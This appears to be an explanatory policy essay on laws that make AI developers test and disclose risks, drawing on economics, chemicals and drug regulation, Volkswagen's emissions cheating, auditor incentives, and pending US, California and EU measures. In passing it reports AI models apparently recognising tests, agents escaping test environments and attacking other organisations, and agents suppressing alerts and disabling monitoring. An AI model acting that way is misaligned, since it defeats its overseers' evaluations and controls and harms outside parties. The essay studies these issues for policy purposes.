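| Compulsory testing and disclosure | $55 million | Not allowed | Tests |

A separate duty to test solves the problem. Alder earns $5 million less than it would by staying ignorant, but customers find out whether the model leaks. Polinsky and Shavell likewise argue that if the government could perfectly regulate how companies acquire information, it should make them disclose it. They add that regulators know too little to do this perfectly.

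The example exaggerates the effect in one way. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a company can still profit from testing when disclosure is compulsory, because it can adjust its price to the result. They therefore predict that compulsory disclosure reduces testing but doesn't eliminate it. Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple description of when each one is.

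A duty to test also does little good if the company can choose a bad test. Suppose Alder can meet the duty with a $500,000 test that misses the flaw nine times out of ten. If customers trust the result, Alder earns $95.5 million on average, compared with $55 million from the good test. But a clean result from the cheap test lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50% to about 47%. The law must therefore set a minimum standard of effort, or at least make the company describe the test well enough for others to recognise a poor one.

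California's SB 53 falls between the last two rows of the table. The law requires Alder to assess its models and follow its own framework, so Alder can't skip testing, but it can decide how thoroughly to look for risks. The EU's code is closer to the last row because it sets standards for testers' skill and suggests how much time they should have.

#### How far the theory goes

Other economic models give more support to compulsory disclosure. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) finds that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on investigation, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Buyers, however, may need to be allowed to keep quiet, or they may not bother to learn something useful. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result if owners already know more than buyers before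 they investigate. AI developers are often in that position, because an engineer may suspect a problem long before a formal test.

Larger penalties don't necessarily lead to more disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay the buyer damages for hiding what he knows. The seller discloses less often as the damages rise, partly because a buyer who expects compensation will pay more when the seller stays silent. That mechanism should matter less under SB 53, because customers don't receive the civil penalty.

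Liability for harm can change the result more. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the company wants to know its future costs. This works for a model that leaks files, but not for a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, because no developer could pay that much.

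### When strangers bear the risk

In these economic models, the people who buy the product are the ones it may hurt. That assumption fits the leaking files but not a pathogen that a stranger makes with Alder-4's help. Customers would pay little extra for proof that Alder-4 can't help someone make a pathogen, so Alder would gain little from a good test result. Letting the company hide bad results would then do little to encourage testing, and the main economic argument for voluntary disclosure is much weaker in this case.

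Companies may test too little for harm to outsiders under either rule. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that the market offers companies little reward for studying such harm, while American injury law gives them a reason not to. Victims generally have to prove that a product caused their injuries, and the manufacturer's own research may be the best evidence. *Choosing Ignorance* argues that a manufacturer that does no research "can generally avoid liability" because plaintiffs and government researchers are unlikely to do the work themselves.

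Wagner's examples include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that A.H. Robins sold in the 1970s. A California court found substantial evidence that the company had consciously decided not to test it before or during its sale. But not testing can also be expensive. Merrell Dow did little safety testing on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and early juries held the company liable for birth defects. Later research found that the drug caused few if any birth defects, so good tests at the start might have protected the company. Court cases give a skewed picture of industry, because a company that tests a product properly and finds nothing wrong seldom ends up in court.

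AI developers have reasons to test their products that A.H. Robins did not have. Customers pay for models that can find flaws in software, though this ability is also dangerous, and a developer needs to know whether a model could attack the developer's own computers. OpenAI expanded its hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra months after SB 53 took effect, then published a Critical rating that obliged it to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have been avoiding bad news, although nobody knows what it would have done without the law. Tests for deception or sabotage have less obvious commercial value, so developers are more likely to neglect them.

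### Toxic chemicals: a duty to report without a duty to test

For decades, American chemicals law required companies to disclose known risks but not to test new chemicals before making them, the combination that worries economists. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtained information that reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk. They also had to notify the agency at least 90 days before making a new chemical and include any safety data they had or could reasonably find, but they didn't have to run any tests first.

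About half of the new chemicals submitted to EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) came with no toxicity data, according to *TSCA and the Future of Chemical Regulation* (2000) by Bergeson, Campbell and Rothenberg, three lawyers who advise the industry. EPA tried to fill the gap by predicting a chemical's effects from its structure. It could order tests, but only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people would be heavily exposed to it. Critics pointed out that EPA needed data to justify ordering tests. *Toxic Substances*, a 1991 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals in the Act's first 15 years. The history *To Test or Not to Test* calls the outcome "institutionalized ignorance". Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests in 2016.

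These figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because companies might have skipped the tests to save money even without a duty to report the results. A basic set of tests cost $175,000 to $200,000 in the 1990s, and an industry representative told Congress that compulsory testing would drive small firms out of the speciality chemicals business.

There is much better evidence that companies failed to report what they already knew. By 1990, some companies were complaining that EPA's very high penalties for late reports discouraged them from searching their own files. The agency responded with a one-time offer, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up would audit its files and submit every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to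 $1 million in total. EPA warned that it intended to actively pursue violations by companies that did not sign up.

A company with many old animal studies would reach the cap after 167 of them and could then submit the rest without paying more. EPA soon made the offer more attractive. The first version required companies to agree that each late study was a violation, but in a later notice, EPA (1991), the agency let them pay without admitting or denying a violation.

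Companies gave EPA 11,000 studies, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, according to Wagner. Hewlett-Packard later did something similar on a smaller scale. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* records that the company audited its facilities under a settlement that capped its liability at $600,000, and submitted nine reports of substantial risk. EPA thought each report could have led to a million-dollar case without the settlement.

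The 11,000 studies don't fit the simplest version of the theory, because the companies had tested at least these chemicals and then failed to report the results despite a legal duty. Some may have honestly misjudged what they had to report, since EPA complained that companies were wrongly discounting serious findings after weighing them against other evidence. Because the penalty per study was low and the total penalty was capped, companies also had good reason to submit doubtful cases, so we can't tell from the number of studies how many revealed a serious danger.

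A similar amnesty might bring out old AI test results. Developers also have large files that they may not have searched properly, as Anthropic discovered when it looked through its transcripts for break-ins. But while a toxicity study can stay useful for decades because the chemical doesn't change, evidence about an AI model loses much of its value once the developer replaces the model, so a report that arrives years late is nearly useless. Amnesties also can't be held regularly, or companies will wait for the next one.

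### Antidepressants: results that the regulator had and doctors did not

Drug companies can't so easily avoid looking for risks, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence from clinical trials before it approves a new drug. Companies have to give the agency their results, including the bad ones, but for many years they did not have to publish the results.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, against what appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only three were published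 as negative.

A doctor who read the journals would therefore have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did, though the drugs still beat a placebo overall. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had turned them down.

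The duties to test and to file results both worked here, but the public still got a distorted picture because filing results with a regulator does not make them public. The EU's arrangement for AI carries the same risk, since developers send officials a full Model Report and publish at most a summary. American state laws require a public summary, but a developer can choose what to emphasise in it, as happened in the 11 misleading articles.

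Missing AI evaluations are harder to detect than missing drug trials were. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had a list of them, with the main outcome that each was supposed to measure. Nobody outside a developer has a complete list of its evaluations. If Alder runs the planning exercise with four sets of prompts and publishes only the lowest score, a reader can't know that the other three exist. Lawmakers could fix this by making developers register tests with a regulator before running them and account for every one afterwards. Registering every quick experiment would be impractical, so the rule would have to be limited to tests that inform a decision to release or use a model.

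### Volkswagen: a product built to pass

Even a compulsory test with a published result can mislead. American regulators certify cars using a laboratory procedure that manufacturers know in advance. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the procedure from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

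Volkswagen sold about 480,000 of these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year onwards, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They exposed the problem when they published their results in 2014. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

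AI models can also recognise tests, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to do. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, and prosecutors could charge people with fraud. But a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and the threat of prison does nothing to prevent that. Checking behaviour in real use is also harder for AI models than for cars. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust on the road, but usually only the developer can see how a model behaves across millions of private conversations. An outside evaluator would need access to those records or to realistic tasks drawn from them.

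Even without any deception, companies may not look beyond a fixed test. Polinsky and Shavell mention a US rule that requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must check resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to check whether the smoke is poisonous. Companies that design their own tests are unlikely to do better. According to *Test Design*, pass/fail certificates tend to dominate the market when sellers choose what information to provide, and a public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

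### Does anyone read the disclosures?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a more basic objection to disclosure laws. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that compulsory disclosure rarely helps the people it is meant to help, such as borrowers, patients and customers agreeing to online contracts. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. At least one of these steps usually fails. Most people don't read the documents, and each new one leaves less attention for the others. Lawmakers like disclosure anyway because it costs the government little and offends few people, but it can take the place of rules that would work better.

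If Alder's transparency report were meant for ordinary customers, the objection would be almost decisive. Few people who use a chatbot to write emails will read a long technical document about virology tests, and those who do can't protect themselves from an epidemic by switching chatbots.

The better defence is that these reports are for specialists. A regulator can compare a report with the company's framework. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover if a developer has weak safeguards. Researchers can spot a bad test and explain the problem to journalists and legislators. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card, and very few people had to read them. Ordinary people benefit from this scrutiny without reading the reports, as they do from building inspections.

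This defence answers only part of the criticism. Specialists also run out of time, especially when every developer uses different tests and formats. They need the number of trials, the prompts and the failures, which companies tend to leave out of public summaries. Insurers will struggle to price coverage for a catastrophe that has never happened, and their policies would cover only a small part of the damage. Most importantly, a specialist who finds a serious problem can do little unless someone has the power to act on it.

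Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning that disclosure rules can take the place of stricter ones is also hard to dismiss. California adopted SB 53 only after its governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and legislators could decide that disclosure is enough. But disclosure can also help them go further, as companies' voluntary warnings did in 2025.

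## Who checks the reports, and what happens when a duty is broken?

Illinois's law and the July FRONTIER Act both let a developer choose and pay the outsider who checks it. Economists who studied this arrangement in Indian factories found that it worked badly. Developers don't pay government testers, but the American testers have little money and recently began answering to the White House. Penalties vary widely. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days.

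### Following a framework and having a good one

Checking whether a company followed its own safety framework is a different job from judging whether the framework is good enough. If Alder, the imaginary developer, promises to have experienced biologists run the planning exercise, a compliance auditor can check their qualifications, the model version and the score. Deciding whether a limit of five steps is too high takes someone who understands pathogens and has the authority to disagree with Alder.

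A law needs both checks, because a careful judgement about the limit doesn't help much if Alder tested the wrong version of the model, and neither does an accurate audit if the limit should have been two.

Compliance audits can also require auditors to make awkward judgements about the companies that pay them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company and its critics disagreed about what a phrase in OpenAI's framework meant. Under an audit law, an auditor paid by OpenAI would have had to decide whether the company's reading was right.

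Khan also points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's June proposal would test whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives deals with part of this problem. If officials think a developer has cut too much from a licensed assessor's report, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction and rule on it within 30 days. The bill sets out no such procedure for the developer's own transparency report.

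### Auditors, assessors and government testers

The July FRONTIER text would create two kinds of private checker, and CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is an existing government one.

| | Annual auditor | Licensed assessor (IVO) | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? | What can the model do? |
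| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems, but the developer may ban note-taking | Much the same, but the developer's restrictions must be narrow and the report must describe any serious limits | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer | The government |
| Who gets the full findings | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary | The government |
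| Security clearance | Not required | Not required | Possible, but the arrangements are incomplete |
| Limit on capacity | Few qualified firms | No licensed firms yet | Small budget |

A developer would have less influence over the licensed assessor than over the auditor. The auditor gives her report to the company, which redacts it before officials see it, but the assessor must send hers to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must tell both within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to check her results.

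But the bill itself doesn't require a developer to follow the assessor's recommendations. Alder would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

Security clearance matters because intelligence agencies may know things about weapons and attackers that a private assessor doesn't. An assessor without clearance might treat a missing laboratory step as a serious obstacle when classified evidence shows that terrorists have already worked it out. Khan argues that this favours government testers, but says the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't yet exist in usable form.

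She also writes that the pool of firms qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". Yet demand for auditors is about to rise, because the six companies in the White House accord are due to hire them by 31 December. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits.

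California has started to regulate auditors through two laws that set standards for third-party audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The version of the bill AB 1405 examined in a 2025 California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and describe their methods before doing any audit that state law required. The new registry must be fully running by 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. That is a year after the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

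### What happened when factories chose their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

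About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, the assigned auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%, so they missed at least 88% of the plants that broke the rule. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

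The Illinois law and the FRONTIER text both bar developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the result, but that doesn't remove the pressure the experiment exposed, because a developer can pay this year's auditor in full and hire a more agreeable one next year. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so an auditor who lost one of them would lose about a fifth of the market. An unpaid evaluator, as METR was for its summaries for Anthropic, avoids pressure over fees but can still lose access.

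Congress could copy the Gujarat system by having developers pay into a common fund and letting the Under Secretary assign the auditors. The closest provision in the FRONTIER text lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an assessor's findings, but the text has no equivalent for the annual audits.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors and how much from rechecking their work. A second team can also measure factory smoke with the same equipment, but two teams may honestly disagree about whether Alder's safeguards are adequate. Factual findings, however, may be easier to recheck for AI than for factories, because Alder can keep an exact copy of the model, the prompts and the answers, while a chimney's smoke changes from day to day.

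### CAISSI and the White House

Government testers don't need repeat business from a developer, but politicians can put pressure on them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said anonymously that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

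Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither report describes an altered finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders would struggle to spot one. In August, members of Congress began asking about the lack of published assessments.

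The centre has also lost two directors this year. The government hired and fired the first within days in April, and the second resigned after a few months. The AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its equivalent. Representative Trahan's office put the budget at $15 million in June. If each tester costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ 25 people and leave nothing for equipment.

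### When time runs out

A shortage of testers matters most if the law sets a deadline for their work. OpenAI's June proposal would require government evaluation before release once CAISSI was ready to do it, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. If they missed their deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline is 30 business days, one team needs 20 to test a model, and three developers submit models on the same day. By the deadline, the team has finished the first model, is halfway through the second, and hasn't started the third, yet all three can go on sale. A developer could even submit during a busy week on purpose.

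Khan points out that the rule would therefore be weakest when the agency was busiest. She suggests funding the agency to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension can be fair to developers if it has a firm end. Without one, a short-staffed agency could keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely, and Alder would lose sales because Congress had not funded enough testers.

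### Evaluators inside the company

A California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, called the ASSURE Act or AB 1, on 7 December 2026, with the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors (Bauer-Kahan's office, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

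Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises the bill as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, and treat AI that speeds up its own development as a catastrophic risk. It also covers emergency shutdowns and a new state centre for frontier AI. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it.

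Someone who works at Alder every day could learn that the staff had run the planning exercise four times and kept only the lowest score. She might also notice that a test environment was unsafe before a model broke out of it. An auditor who came once a year would probably arrive too late to prevent the escape.

An AI evaluator may come to think like a colleague of the people she checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long they can stay at one site. AI evaluators may need stricter limits, because the company they evaluate could also offer them a job. Khan thinks movement between companies and government is almost unavoidable, since few people outside the companies have the skills. She recommends cooling-off periods and rules that keep people from judging their former employers.

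AB 1 could also clash with federal law. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the June draft in Congress might conflict with some of California's proposals. The July FRONTIER text would bar states from requiring developers to undergo new third-party audits of catastrophic risk, which seems to rule out AB 1's central measure.

### Employees as a check

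An engineer knows which tests she ran, including any that nobody mentions to outsiders. SB 53 gives unusually strong protection to employees who work on safety risks. If a safety engineer sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, Alder must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A contractor or salesperson who saw the same document would have to rely on other laws.

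The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The July FRONTIER text has no whistleblower section, although it would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. Congress could easily fill this gap. Khan cites American financial law and SB 53 as models. But she warns that OpenAI's proposal would protect reports of "severe risks" without defining them, and an engineer shouldn't have to guess whether a court would consider a risk severe.

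Protection from dismissal may not persuade an employee to report her company if she owns valuable shares in it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial regulator can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. A similar reward under SB 53 would be at most $300,000 for a single violation, because the maximum fine is $1 million.

### How much can a violation cost?

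Suppose Alder earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in Alder's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER July text, a violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 5 hours |
| FRONTIER July text, defying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | 2 days |
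| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $1.5 billion | 11 days |

Alder could profit from breaking California's law even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. Suppose a new model will raise its revenue by 10%, and proper testing takes four weeks. Skipping the tests would bring in about $380 million. The EU's maximum fine would make skipping them unprofitable if Alder thought it had more than about a 25% chance of paying it.

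These are maximum penalties, and regulators often settle for less. A company may also care more about its reputation, its customers or its employees' trust than about a fine. But a penalty meant to deter has to bear some relation to what the company gains. A fixed sum in dollars becomes weaker as AI companies grow, while the EU's percentage adjusts automatically.

How much a prosecutor must prove also affects deterrence. SB 53 and the FRONTIER text both excuse misleading statements that were honest and reasonable, but the FRONTIER text also requires a prosecutor to prove that the developer knew its statement was misleading. This extra requirement mainly protects careless developers, since a manager who never read the test results can't knowingly misreport them. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer for negligent violations as well as deliberate ones.

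### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit relies on laws older than SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), these are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance provisions, which protect rights that a community shares.

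Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. The complaint states that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also cites OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

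OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The first point may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it doesn't rebut the accusation of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public. On that question, the gap between 80 and 27 looks bad but could have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI publishing only the more serious incidents.

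Such explanations are less useful against a deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because the state generally has to show that the public was likely to be misled, not that the company meant to mislead it. SB 53 would have allowed a good-faith defence, and its incident rules might not have covered a break-in not known to have hurt anyone.

The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and courts can count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and surrender any profits from the practices. He is asking for court orders to stop the practices too, and those orders could change how OpenAI tests its models more than any fine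 would.

The case could affect how much developers disclose. If Bonta wins because OpenAI did not disclose incidents, other companies will have a reason to publish more. If the strongest evidence against OpenAI comes from its own candid reports, other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish less.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

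Some lawyers argue that the Commission can't act because the AI Act exempts research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they ran laboratory tests and that nobody intended the models to reach the real world. They could also point out that the Hugging Face attack happened in July, before the Commission's powers took effect.

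The Commission has a reasonable reply. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption would also fit poorly if the tested model was already on sale. The Commission's argument is weaker for a model that the company had never released. If the companies win on this point, the EU would have much less control over the tests in which this year's break-ins happened than over released models.

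### Stopping a model, and paying for the damage

SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that term as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, so the Secretary arguably would not need evidence of a plot before acting.

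A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days, though it could end sooner if the developer asked for a hearing. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this in an emergency. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court, but generally not a provisional one. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

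The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. This would protect developers from informal pressure. But if the Secretary was slow to act or reluctant to offend the company, no other federal official could step in.

Victims can also sue for compensation, which gives developers a reason to prevent harm that regulators overlook. Khan criticises OpenAI's proposal for promising liability for severe harm without saying how careful a developer must be, who may sue, or how much following the rules protects the developer. The last question could decide many cases. If compliance were a complete defence, Alder could defeat a victim's claim by showing that it had followed its own weak framework. If compliance were only evidence of care, a jury could still find that a limit of seven steps was careless.

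The July text does not shield developers in this way, but it would protect licensed assessors from almost all claims over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct, and an assessor who had followed the bill's rules could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, few firms would accept a job that might expose them to trillions of dollars in claims. But an assessor who carelessly approved Alder-4 would risk only its licence and reputation.
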